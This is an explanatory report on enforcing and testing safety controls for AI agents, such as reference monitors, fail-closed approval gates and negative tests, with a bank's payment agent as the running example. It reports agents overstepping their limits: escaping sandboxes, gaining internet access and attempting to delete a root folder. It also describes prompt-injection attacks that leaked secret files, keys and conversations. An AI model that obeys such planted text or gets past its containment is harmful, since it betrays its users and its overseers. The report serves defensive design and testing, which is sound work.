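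The result of combining two inputs has the stricter of their profiles, only the tools they share, and the smaller of their budgets. It requires approval if either input does, and keeps every record that either input requires. Tripathi and colleagues prove, component by component, that the result is never looser than either input and no stricter than the two inputs require.

Suppose the bank's agent has a High profile and no email tool, and it calls a correspondence agent that has a Low profile and can send email. The combined call runs at High, and email is unavailable because only one of the agents has it. The bank's agent therefore cannot bypass its limits by asking another agent to email the customer.

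The proof assumes that the component making the decision has the right facts. Tripathi and colleagues express this as a bound:

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(wrong facts) + Pr(unsafe action allowed | right facts)

The algebra covers only the last term. In a test on the researchers' own workload, the system blocked, redirected or held for approval 798 of 842 unsafe actions. A simpler system of user roles and lists of allowed tools caught 565. The stricter system also interrupted 46 of 1,094 safe actions, twice as many as the simpler one, and completed 86.9% of tasks, compared with 90.7% for the simpler one. The stricter system caught all 104 attempts to escape a strict profile through a sub-agent.

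Tripathi and colleagues attribute the 44 misses to wrong or missing facts, such as incomplete tool descriptions and misclassified documents. The system did worst on attempts to escape the sandbox or network, catching 34 of 43. Recording a credential as read-only when it allows writes is the same kind of error, and no rule for combining policies will correct it.

### Would two assessors agree?

Nobody yet knows whether different institutions would describe the same deployment the same way using the Agent Reliability Profile. The profile is a working draft from September 2026, and its examples are illustrations. Hsu and colleagues describe compiling profiles for real deployments as the next step. They also plan to test agreement by having different institutions classify the same deployments.

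In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 60% of the controls and were within one point on 96.7%, but a one-point difference can change the result where a single score decides the tier. Their disagreements were concentrated where a document described a control but there was nothing specific to inspect.

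*AgentStripes* (2026) rates the maturity of agents using a file of evidence and a panel of judges. When an assessment was repeated with a new file and a new panel, the headline level matched in 11 of 22 cases. When only the panel changed, it matched in all eight cases. That sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from gathering the evidence. The detailed ratings also suggest this, because 219 of the 871 ratings in those 22 cases differed, and 116 of the 219 were items that one panel rated and the other left unassessed.

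Labels can also change when the evidence stays the same. Dutta and Moharir applied a second formula to their 13 inventories. The two formulas ranked the agents in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave an agent the same label, out of five possible, only 46% of the time.

Assessors using the Agent Reliability Profile will probably agree most on the action classes, at least where they can look up access rights. Agreeing on the domain will be harder, since each institution writes its own. Some actions are also hard to classify. A case note that triggers a customer email is A5 by its form and A7 by its effect, and Hsu and colleagues expect such cases to take up committee time. A bank that wants consistent profiles should probably spend less effort refining the definition of "medium" and more making sure every assessor looks at the same credentials.

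### Who gains from a lower class?

The Agent Reliability Profile makes it harder for a team to claim a lower class to get easier approval, because software compares the policy with the actual settings, unsupported entries stay visible, and a named owner signs the result. At the lowest level of assurance, however, the institution still chooses which documents and settings to include, so a team could leave out a crucial credential.

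A team could also define the domain so narrowly that the tests are easy, then argue after an accident that the case was out of scope. The domain rule partly closes this loophole, since the agent should have stopped at the domain's edge, but it only helps if testers have tried to lead the agent past that edge.

The policy algebra reduces the benefit of understating an agent's risk. An agent's effective profile is the strictest of those set by the platform, the team, the user, the agent's configuration and the approval to publish it. A team that labels its agent Low on a platform set to High still gets High. Someone still has to set the platform's profile honestly, but that is one decision to check instead of thousands.

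The institutions helping to write the scheme also have interests. According to MLCommons, its financial services working group includes several banks and is co-chaired by Michael Hsu, a former head of the US regulator for national banks. The banks know how their systems work, but they would also use these profiles to reassure their supervisors. Hsu and colleagues leave it to pilots to show whether their safeguards against favourable classification are enough. They sensibly judge the first real tests by whether the findings surprise the institutions, for example by revealing permissions broader than the policy allows. If the pilots find nothing of the kind, weak testing is the more likely explanation.

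## What must the architecture guarantee?

The claim for the payment-exceptions agent includes the words "cannot move funds". The bank can make that true only by building the system so that no model output leads to a payment. An architectural invariant is a property like this one, which belongs to the system's structure and must hold in every run, whatever the model outputs.

Decades before language models, computer security researchers worked out most of the invariants that agents need, because operating systems have always had to run programs that nobody fully trusts. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that stands between a program and the resources it uses, and allows or refuses each request. The system must invoke the monitor on every request, the program must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify.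 Two of the design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975 for protecting information in computers matter particularly here. Complete mediation requires a check on every access. Fail-safe defaults means that access depends on a rule that permits it, so the system refuses any request that nobody foresaw.

With an agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, argues for treating the model this way however well its developers trained it. The system should stop a forbidden action whether it results from an attacker's text, an ordinary mistake or a misaligned goal. The reference monitor becomes an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed action. It might be part of the harness,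 a proxy on the network or the payment system's permission check. Most deployments need several enforcement points, which together must cover every route by which the agent can act.

### Eight invariants for an agent

The list below combines the older principles with recent work on agents and does not appear in any single source. It was tested against the bank's profile. Removing any invariant makes some line of the profile false or, in one case, impossible to prove.

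1. Every consequential action passes an enforcement point. This is complete mediation, from Anderson and from Saltzer and Schroeder. Suppose the bank's harness checks every tool call, but one of the tools runs Python scripts. A script can write straight to the case database, while the harness registers only "run script". The line "The harness holds each material action until a person approves it" is then false, even if the approval step works perfectly for everything that reaches it.

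2. The agent holds no credential that opens another route. This follows from least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which gives each component only the permissions its task needs. If the agent can read a stronger key in a settings file or a colleague's saved script, "Its access to payment records is read-only" is false. The safest arrangement is to keep keys away from the agent altogether. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor that can add the credential to a web request after approving it.

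3. The agent cannot change its policy, permissions or logs. Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement covers more than it first appears to. In one attack that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses, a malicious document or website planted instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Few people would have listed that memory as part of the configuration. For logs, Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, specify an append-only record, to which software can add entries but whose old entries it cannot alter. If the bank's agent could delete an entry, "logs every tool call" would be false.

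4. The tool list is closed and versioned. Bhattarai and Vu let the model propose actions only from a finite vocabulary. A checker that contains no language model decides on each proposal, and a separate adapter turns an approved one into the real call. The bank's line "It reads, analyses, drafts and writes internal notes" becomes false on the day somebody adds a "resend payment" tool to a shared catalogue. With version numbers, an assessor can at least tell which list the tests covered.

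5. Prohibited actions are unavailable, not merely discouraged. Hsu and colleagues want agent platforms to make such actions "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy", and their catalogue of controls includes leaving a capability out entirely. An enforcement point has to judge every request correctly, whereas a missing tool leaves nothing to judge. If the bank's agent has an email tool and only an instruction not to use it, the profile's "cannot contact anyone outside the bank" is false.

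6. A broken control blocks the action. Engineers call this failing closed. Fail-safe defaults come close, but they deal with a missing rule, and here the component that applies the rules is missing. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, regard blocking as the only acceptable default where regulation requires a guarantee, and want a timeout to count as a block. Otherwise the bank's line about approval has an unwritten ending, "unless the approval service is down", and an attacker who can crash the service can get past it. The price is that an outage stops every agent, so the service needs a backup.

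7. A record of each session's effective permissions exists outside the agent's reach. This one comes from Hsu and colleagues. Effective permissions are what the session could really do once its tools, credentials and platform rules had combined. An ordinary log would look the same after six quiet months whether or not the agent could have moved funds. Removing the record makes no line of the profile false, but nobody could later show that "cannot move funds" was true last Tuesday.

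8. A person can halt it. Hsu and colleagues list hooks for interrupting a task and a tested kill switch among their controls. At tier T2 a person must be able to carry on at any moment, so without a working stop the claim to T2 is false. The stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. It also has to reach scripts and sub-agents that the model started earlier, which is a good reason to put it at the enforcement points and not only in the harness's main loop.

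The list omits Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small because it concerns how to build an enforcement point. But the monitor's size largely determines whether anyone can establish the other properties. Bhattarai and Vu limit their trusted software to a parser, a policy engine, a component that labels and checks information flows, the tool adapters and the log, none of which contains a language model. The package service through which OpenAI's agents escaped was poorly suited to be an enforcement point. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the escape as a failure of complete mediation, and adds that the service's shared storage let agents in supposedly separate sandboxes communicate with each other.

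### What a platform needs as well

Many companies now build agents on a shared platform. At Stripe, for example, one agent service can use over a thousand skills and tools, and teams can build and change their own agents at any time. Hsu and colleagues would require six properties of such a platform before it could have its own risk profile.

| Required of the platform | Nearest invariant for a single agent |
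|---|---|
| Software caps the autonomy tier of every agent, with a defined gate for exceptions | The agent cannot change its permissions |
| A closed, versioned registry of skills and tools, with standards for admission | The tool list is closed and versioned |
| The platform works out each session's effective limits and records them permanently | The same |
| Technical barriers keep each session's data separate | No credential opens another route (for data only) |
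| Version control covers the technical components | Part of the versioned tool list |
| A map shows which agents depend on which component | None |

The dependency map matters far more for twenty thousand agents than for one, because a single faulty component could affect many of them at once.

A more worrying gap is that none of the six properties requires the platform to fail closed or gives a person a way to halt a session. A platform could satisfy all six and still let actions through whenever its policy service crashed. Hsu and colleagues call for adversarial testing of sessions, which might expose this flaw, but only if a tester thinks of crashing the service. Their catalogue of 55 controls includes a kill switch, but institutions choose which controls to adopt and could leave it out. A bank that adopts the scheme should add requirements for the platform to fail closed and for a person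 to be able to halt a session.

### Why an instruction is not enforcement

Kaptein and colleagues give a compact way to see the difference. They define a policy as a function that a checker evaluates before each action:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s\* is the action it proposes next, and Σ holds facts about other agents in the organisation. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a simple case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns either 0 or 1. A prompt does not fit the definition because it does not evaluate the proposed action. It makes some actions less likely, but it cannot block a forbidden action once the model proposes it.

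The paper also separates voluntary from enforced compliance. Compliance is voluntary if the agent can skip calling the checker, and enforced if the architecture lets no action execute without passing the checker. The distinction is useful because a voluntary checker can closely resemble an enforcement point. It may run on a separate server, apply strict rules and keep excellent logs of every request it receives.

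Enforced and voluntary compliance are easy to confuse, as the paper's own example shows. Its reference implementation is a product from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated, and in it "agents call the engine before each step". If fixed code in the harness makes that call, and the tools refuse any request that skipped it, compliance is enforced. If the agent can reach a tool some other way, compliance is voluntary by the paper's definition. The description does not specify which is the case. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

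Palumbo and colleagues do have experiments. Their system, FORGE, wraps the points where an agent's software calls tools or sends web requests. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules such as this one:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". FORGE blocks an action that sends something outside, has been influenced by untrusted input, and carries secret information. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Secrecy spreads through dependencies in the same way.

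| Test | Instructions only | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that emailed out a secret file (5 trials, GPT-4.1-mini) | 5 | 0 |
| Unapproved queries to a drug database (15 trials, GPT-4.1) | 40 | 0 |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark (GPT-4o) | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Normal AgentDojo tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed (average of three models) | 74.7% | 81.5% |

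In the first test, the user asked the agent to summarise an outside document and email the summary. The document contained instructions, disguised as a compliance audit, to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. Although the prompt told the agent not to leak data, it sent the plans every time. FORGE prevented the leak under all three policy set-ups that Palumbo and colleagues tried, and the agent still completed every harmless version of the task.

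In the drug-database test, agents needed approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. With instructions alone, they made 40 queries without approval. With FORGE running, they attempted just as many, but it blocked all 40, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. The extra steps raised the average time per trial from 59 to 67 seconds.

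Five attacks on a small 2025 model are weak evidence of how often a current model would obey its prompt, though it probably would at least sometimes. The AgentDojo comparison is stronger evidence, with 949 attacked runs in each of five rounds. Its baseline included a prompt-based defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. But GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer models may well bring the 14.1% down a long way without enforcement. Even a much lower rate would not support the claim in the bank's profile that the agent cannot move funds.

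The airline result shows that enforcement can improve performance. Both groups of agents had the same written rules, but when FORGE blocked an agent, it explained why, so the agent could correct a mistake that would otherwise have spoiled the task. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro slipped from 82.5% to 81.0%.

### Effects the monitor cannot see

FORGE guarantees that an action the rules deny never executes, provided two conditions hold. Every action must pass through the rule check (complete mediation), and the facts supplied to the rules must correctly describe what happened, which Palumbo and colleagues call faithful observation. FORGE does not cover agent code that opens a raw network connection without using the libraries FORGE wraps. In the AgentDojo tests, 0.9% of attacks were scored as successes, including some blocked attempts, which the benchmark also scores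 as successes. Excluding those, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, all through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

A formal proof does not remove these conditions. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) considers an agent that a security firm hires out to probe a client's websites. A monitor enforces a contract that allows the agent only to read pages on the client's own domain. If a page hides an instruction to send the findings elsewhere and the agent tries to comply, the monitor blocks the request because the address is out of scope, regardless of why the agent tried. David and colleagues proved that every sequence of actions the monitor allows satisfies the contract, whatever the model does, and checked the core proofs by computer. But the theorem assumes that every relevant effect reaches the monitor, and a proof checker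 cannot confirm this for a deployed system such as a bank's server.

Where the monitor sits also determines which rules it can apply. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can identify which machine the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether a web request reads a page or submits a form. A rule about request types therefore needs a monitor where the traffic is readable. Wherever the monitor sits, the guarantee does not cover information that an agent hides in the timing of its requests or inside permitted content.

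An action can also pass through an enforcement point that misjudges it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but `ping`, which normally just tests whether a machine is reachable, had been classed as harmless and was allowed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a hidden instruction in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them into the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

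The most awkward effects for the bank are those the agent causes through people. The payment-exceptions agent may write internal notes, so the monitor allows one that wrongly reports "payee confirmed by phone". A colleague who trusts the note may release the payment. The money would then be gone, even though the line "cannot move funds" would still be true of the agent. Bhattarai and Vu accept that their architecture prevents unauthorised actions but not harm through authorised ones.

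### Rules that are hard to write down

Software cannot enforce a policy such as "Do not share sensitive data" as written. An account number is normal in a case note, but emailing it to the wrong customer is a breach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the meaning of words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depends on context in a way that formal policy languages cannot express. Somebody has to decide in advance which records and fields are sensitive, and for which recipients.

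A language model can help translate a written policy into formal rules. FORGE offers this, with checks that every requirement in the text has a rule and that every rule has a requirement behind it. Palumbo and colleagues state that the translation itself is not guaranteed to be correct. If a second model instead judges each action against the original wording, that model becomes the reference monitor. An attacker can try to persuade it, and nobody can verify it in Anderson's sense.

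A blunter rule is often better. The bank's profile states that the agent cannot contact anyone outside the bank, rather than that it will contact customers only when appropriate. An engineer can build a block on outside contact, and a tester can try to break it. The bank still needs to make "material action" equally concrete by listing the fields and operations that count as material. Until it does, its approval gate has no definite rule to apply.

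Other policies are hard to state because no single action violates them. Reading a database and sending an external email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak the database. Access control cannot distinguish such a leak from harmless use of the same two permissions. Kaptein and colleagues describe a harder case at a financial firm that must keep its advisers and traders apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its permissions, so only a monitor that tracks both can detect the breach.

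For most policies, such a monitor can keep a running record of a few facts about each task instead of rereading the whole history at every step. These facts might include the most sensitive data the agent has touched, whether a person has approved anything, and how many steps have passed. This works as long as the agent is not planning around the rules. Kaptein and colleagues concede that an agent with a long memory and access to its own policy scores could learn to assemble a forbidden result from steps that each score low.

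### What strict rules cost

FORGE tracks influence between events, but nobody can yet trace which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so FORGE treats each output as depending on every message in the input. Once the model has read one untrusted web page and one secret file, everything it produces from that input is treated as both tainted and secret, and a strict rule blocks a lot of legitimate work. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues also tested a stricter policy, which refused consequential actions whenever the agent's context contained untrusted content. It cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of normal tasks. With the rule that allowed 0.9% of attacks, the agent completed 62.5%, because that rule took into account whether the user had requested the action and where the action's target had come from.

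Adding many policies has a similar effect. Kaptein and colleagues combine separate policy results into one score, v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…. If twenty policies each give an action a 5% chance of violation, the combined score is about 64%, and the system may block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats the policies as independent, which they often won't be.

A monitor that can delay its decision can recover some of the lost work. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a code repository. The guide tells it to install a hook, a script that runs automatically with each later commit. Many legitimate guides do the same, so refusing would break ordinary work, but allowing it might plant an attack. KAIROS holds the change back and lets the agent continue with a private copy of the files.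 When the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy refuses the request. A separate language model, which decides doubtful cases, then uses this evidence to discard the hook.

With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, KAIROS cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of normal tasks, about the same as with no defence. A version that refused every doubtful action completed only 42.7%, and any difference in security was within the variation between runs. In another test, where the attacker could adapt its injections to the defence, 8.8% succeeded, mostly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. These tests used simulated tools, so they measure the quality of KAIROS's decisions but don't test its isolation. They still suggest that much of the task failure under strict rules comes from having to decide too early. This approach suits the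 bank's agent because its drafts and case notes can nearly always wait.

### Agents without a fixed tool list

The closed tool list is the invariant most open to objection. A coding agent writes new programs as it works, so its harness may list a single tool, "run command", that can do almost anything. If only agents with narrowly defined tools can have a profile, the scheme excludes many of the most useful agents.

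Bhattarai and Vu reply that the restriction is a feature. A deployer can add any legitimate action to the list, and the only thing they can never add is unbounded, free-form execution. That is a good answer for a payments agent, but it doesn't help a bank whose programmers want free-form execution.

Hempel and colleagues offer a better approach, which is to restrict the agent to a fixed list of exits instead of a fixed list of tools. KAIROS runs an unmodified agent inside a small virtual machine whose only connections to the outside are a shared folder, a network proxy and the user's terminal. Tool calls, typed commands and scripts the agent has just written all reach the monitor as the same file and network operations, so the agent can invent new tools without creating new exits. Every outside effect must pass the monitor, and any effect it refuses never becomes visible outside. Hempel and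 colleagues claim this even for a fully hostile agent, provided that the virtual machine is not breached and there is no other channel out. They do not promise that the monitor will always release the right effects.

However, a monitor this far out detects operations but little of their meaning. A harness can recognise "release payment", while a network proxy receives a web request to an internal address and needs a rule that connects the request to the payment. Claims about where an open-ended agent's effects may go are therefore easier to support than claims about what those effects mean. For example, a profile can realistically state that the agent changes nothing outside a given folder. It is much harder to show that the agent writes only internal notes, and the profile should not include that claim unless the system that stores the notes also enforces the limit.

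Agents that pick their tools while running are an easier case. Hsu and colleagues allow this on platforms, as long as the agents choose from a controlled registry and the platform records which tools each session received. The platform then has a closed list of tools, although nobody knows beforehand which of them an agent will use.

A legacy system, such as a bank's thirty-year-old payment software, may offer hundreds of functions, some undocumented, through a single powerful account. Hsu and colleagues recommend close scrutiny of any deployment whose owner cannot produce a tool list on request, whatever tier it claims. They ask readers whether the framework should accommodate legacy systems or record a gap. Often the bank can avoid the question by placing a small gateway in front of the old software. The gateway holds the account's password and forwards only a few named queries, so the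 agent's tool list is closed even though the software's is not. If the bank cannot build a gateway and the agent has to log in with the powerful account, a "read-only" claim is false and the framework should record the gap.

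## How do you test that a control exists and works?

Suppose the bank's engineers believe they have put a gateway in front of its old payment software, kept payment credentials out of the agent's reach, and added a gate in the harness that holds material actions for approval. Someone still has to test whether these controls exist and work. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agent products and found that they had put various safeguards in place but lacked reliable methods for judging whether these worked. The developers typically relied on rules in the prompt, which one of them called "not really constraints". A security team had flagged another developer's agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level directory of a computer.

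### Four questions about one control

Asking whether a system has an approval gate involves four questions: whether a gate was designed, whether it is running in the system, whether it holds the requests it should, and whether every request to the case database goes through it. A gate can meet any of the first three conditions and still fail the next.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to assessing security controls, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods: examining documents, settings and activities; interviewing the people responsible; and testing the control by exercising it and comparing the result with what should have happened. Auditors also distinguish between design effectiveness, which means that a control would meet its objective if operated as described, and operating effectiveness, which means that it did operate that way, usually over a period of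 months.

| Question | Main method | Auditors' term | For the approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it designed? | Examine, interview | Design effectiveness | A specification lists the operations the gate must hold |
| Is it present? | Examine the live settings | Operating effectiveness | The running harness includes the gate |
| Does it stop what it should? | Test | Operating effectiveness | An unapproved change to a case record does not execute |
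| Does it cover every route? | Examine, then test each route | Both | No change reaches the case database except through the gate |

Interviews are useful for finding out what to look for, because an engineer may remember a shared account that isn't in any diagram. But they are poor evidence that a control is present. Everyone at Anthropic and Irregular could have told an interviewer in good faith that the test machines had no internet access.

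The bank will want to run most of the tests below on a copy of the system, since crashing the approval service on a working day would disrupt many people's work, but the results will then describe only the copy. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide the case for trusting a system into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, they concluded that agents mainly weaken the argument, so an organisation can complete all the required tests without having grounds for its claim about the system in use. The bank's argument must compare the copy with the live deployment, covering at least the software versions, tool lists, credentials and network rules. The bank should also repeat the harmless tests on the live system.

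### Comparing the policy with live permissions

The tester starts with the action classes that the profile permits. For each credential the agent can reach, the tester gets the current rights from the systems that enforce them, such as the payment software and the bank's identity service. The list must include rights from groups and shared accounts. A settings file in the agent's code repository is not a substitute, because it records only what somebody meant to deploy. For the same reason, the tester reads the tool list from the running harness. The tester then assigns every right and tool to an action class.

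The test fails if anything falls outside the permitted classes. It also fails if nobody can explain what a right does, because the bank cannot then claim to know what the agent can do.

This comparison found a problem at a company that used agents to approve customers for a consumer credit product. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes how the company automated its Know Your Customer (KYC) process, the identity and background checks that financial firms must run on new customers. The agents used production service accounts with far more permissions than any one task needed. The company's access system could not limit a credential to one agent's job, so broad accounts became the default. Access reviews found rights that no role justified. No agent had misused these rights, so a review of the agents' behaviour would not have revealed the problem.

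### Sending the forbidden request directly

If a tester checks "cannot move funds" by asking the agent to release a payment and the agent refuses, the tester learns only that the model declined that request. The gateway may not have received anything to block.

A better negative test, meaning one that attempts a forbidden action and passes only if something stops it, leaves the model out. The tester writes the request that the harness would have sent and submits it at the enforcement point under the agent's identity. For the bank, the steps might be:

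1. Create two identical test payments between accounts that the bank owns, and hold both as exceptions.
2. Release one of them using an account that has the right to do so. This should succeed.
3. Submit the same request for the other payment under the agent's identity.
4. Look up the second payment in the payment system's own records, and find the refusal in the enforcement point's log.

The second payment should still be on hold, and the log should show that the control named in the profile refused the request. If the payment went through, the claim is false. If another component refused it, the money is safe for now, but the profile names the wrong control and somebody might remove the one that blocked the payment. If step 2 also failed, the test is inconclusive, because the request may have contained a typing error.

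Step 2 is a positive control, a check that the test could have come out differently. Xi (2026), in *Persona—Execution Separation*, used two to test a design that lets people edit an agent's instructions and tone without affecting its audited work. In an experiment with coding agents on five models, edits to the agent's style left its sequence of steps unchanged in 25 of 25 runs. That alone could mean the software ignored every kind of input, so Xi also changed the procedure itself and, separately, connected the style text to the procedure. Each change altered the sequence of steps in all 25 runs.

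Xi's work also shows that a system can pass a negative test without having a control, so a behavioural test alone cannot establish that a control exists. An older version of the platform kept the agent's persona and its audited work together, yet edits to the persona did not affect the work. This was only because nobody had connected the two, and no rule prevented anyone from doing so later. When Xi connected them, the output changed in both trial runs on each of two models.

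Testers can also submit forbidden requests in bulk. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues did this in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), using the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo. They put a gateway with two rules in front of the benchmark's tools. The destination of any consequential action had to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory, and high-risk actions such as deletions needed a matching word in the user's request. To simulate an agent that obeyed the attacker completely, they replayed the tool calls that the benchmark lists for each attacker's goal, without running a model.

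The benchmark pairs user tasks with attacks, and 588 of its 949 pairs had a goal that could be judged in the replay. The gateway blocked the attack in 523 of those pairs, or 88.9%. It blocked 143 of 144 attacks on the banking tasks but only 79 of 120 on the travel tasks. Most of the attacks it missed worked through the content of an action whose destination was acceptable, and neither rule inspected content. Ali and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the gateway refused at least one of its listed calls, so another sequence of calls might still reach the same goal. The replay cannot show what a live agent would do after a refusal.

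The bank's tester should also resubmit a request that a person has approved and the system has already carried out, and check that the system refuses it. Xi found that the pilot system could accept one approval twice, and fixed the fault. The prototype that Ali and colleagues built keeps no record of the requests it has processed, so it would accept an exact copy of a valid one.

### Switching a control off

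To test whether the approval gate fails closed, the tester stops the approval service and submits a change that a person would normally approve. The change should wait or fail, and the case record should stay unchanged. The tester then repeats this with the service running but too slow to answer, and again with the policy checker and the log down. If any change gets through, the gate does not fail closed. The tester also restarts the service to check that held actions do not all execute at once on records that have since changed.

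The test covers the log because the profile claims that the harness logs every tool call. In the design by Guda and colleagues, the system records each call before making it. If the software crashes during a call, the log still contains a record of the unfinished call, which an investigator can follow up.

Switching controls off one at a time also shows how much each of them contributes. Ali and colleagues built a prototype with several layers, in which a request x executes only under this rule:

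Execute(x) ⟺ A(x) ∧ P(x) ∧ V(x) ∧ (R(x) ≤ τ)

The symbol "⟺" means "if and only if" and "∧" means "and". A(x) requires a valid signature on the request's credential. P(x) requires the request to satisfy four fixed rules about roles, restricted data, data ownership and trust in delegated requests. V(x) requires a valid attestation, a report showing that the software about to carry out the action is the expected version. R(x) is a risk score from 0 to 100, and τ is the highest score allowed (75 in the main test).

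Ali and colleagues generated 2,000 synthetic requests and ran them all through six configurations. Of these requests, 1,093 were attacks of eight kinds. The system was supposed to allow 555 of the others and refuse the remaining 352, which were harmless but asked for tools or data that the requester had no right to use.

| Configuration | Attacks blocked, of 1,093 | Legitimate requests refused, of 555 |
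|---|---|---|
| Access by role | 737 (67.4%) | 0 |
| Access by role, limited to the requester's own organisation | 790 (72.3%) | 0 |
| Full policy and risk score | 815 (74.6%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Policy plus signed credentials | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Policy plus attestation | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| All layers | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |

The full policy layer blocked 78 more attacks than role-based access did, but blocking 53 of those required only a rule against accessing another organisation's data, which an ordinary access list can include. Across ten sets of generated requests, the policy layer's average advantage over role-based access was 6.2 percentage points, which fell to 2.3 points when the access list included that rule.

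Signed credentials and attestation each blocked the same eight extra attacks in the table because every attacker in the test data with a bad credential also had a bad attestation. When Ali and colleagues assigned the two faults independently, 92 attacks got past the policy across the ten sets. Credential checks alone caught 61 of them, attestation alone caught 58, and the two together caught all 92. A bank that tests two controls only against attacks that trigger both could easily conclude that one is redundant and remove it to save money.

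The last two configurations also contain a placeholder for an isolation layer. It converts the request to a standard format and computes a digital fingerprint of it, but creates no boundary around the running software. Ali and colleagues clearly label the layer as simulated and make no claims for it, so the table contains no evidence about isolation. Somebody who counted the layers in a diagram of the system could still mistake it for a working one, which is a good reason to inspect the running configuration before interpreting any test scores.

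The percentages are not reliable estimates of real-world protection, since the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules. For example, every configuration blocked all 151 attempts to gain extra privileges, because each one involved a tool outside the requester's permitted list. That result shows that the rule was present, but it is weak evidence that the rule would resist a cleverer attacker. By contrast, 57.9% of the memory-poisoning attacks, which corrupt what an agent has stored for later use, succeeded against all the layers together. Those requests involved permitted tools and data, so the fixed rules did not block them, and few of the risk scores were high enough to change the outcome.

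### Listing every route

It is better to start at the payment system and work backwards, because a tester who starts with the agent's tools will find the routes its developers had in mind but may miss others. The tester lists every account, interface, file transfer and scheduled job that can change a payment, and checks whether anything the agent does could trigger it. Every route should either be closed to the agent or pass through an enforcement point. The tester confirms this by sending a forbidden request down each route.

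The bank can check its finished list of routes against the records of the payment system and case database. Every change those records attribute to the agent should have a matching entry in the enforcement point's log. If a change has no matching entry, either the list is missing a route or the log is incomplete. Changes made through a shared account are harder to match, which is another reason to give the agent its own identity.

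Xi ran similar checks before and after a redesign of a pilot platform that provides "digital employees" to financial institutions. The checks traced how an edit to an agent's persona (its instructions and tone) or a piece of company data could cross between the freely editable side and the audited side.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People can edit the persona in only one place | Fail | Fail as first worded, pass as revised |
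| No second editable copy of the persona exists | Fail | Pass |
| Company data cannot be written to the personal side | Pass | Pass |
| Only approved kinds of information cross between the sides | Fail | Fail as first worded, pass as revised |
| Edits to the persona do not reach the audited side | Pass | Pass |

The recorded failures are useful because they show that the checks could find problems. Only one of the three failures became a pass under the original wording, though. The persona could still be edited in more than one place, so Xi relied instead on evidence that it no longer entered the audited work. The system also still returned document text where the first design had allowed only summaries, and the revised criterion permits this if a filter masks sensitive data. Both revisions may be reasonable, and Xi reports both readings openly. But changing a criterion in a risk profile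 changes the claim, so the bank would have to rewrite the profile before recording a pass.

These were code reviews, which Xi distinguishes from tests of the running system. One runtime measurement also showed where a control applied. Xi timed the platform's controls to see how much they slowed the work down, and found no timings for the approval check during fixed procedures. Tool calls inside those procedures do not go through the check, because the platform uses it only to authorise a different type of task. This was not a malfunction, but a reader of the architecture diagram might well have assumed that the check covered those calls. Counting how often each control runs is an easy way to catch such assumptions.

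A list of routes contains only those somebody thought of, so it makes sense to have an attacker look for more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company currently contains models during research. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI now surrounds its research models with three barriers: a sandbox that limits their permissions, a virtual machine that separates their work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company uses teams of its strongest models to attack these barriers continually. It also monitors everything the models output, rather than relying on the attacks to find every gap. This monitoring caught a research model getting limited internet access on 20 September.

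### Timing a halt

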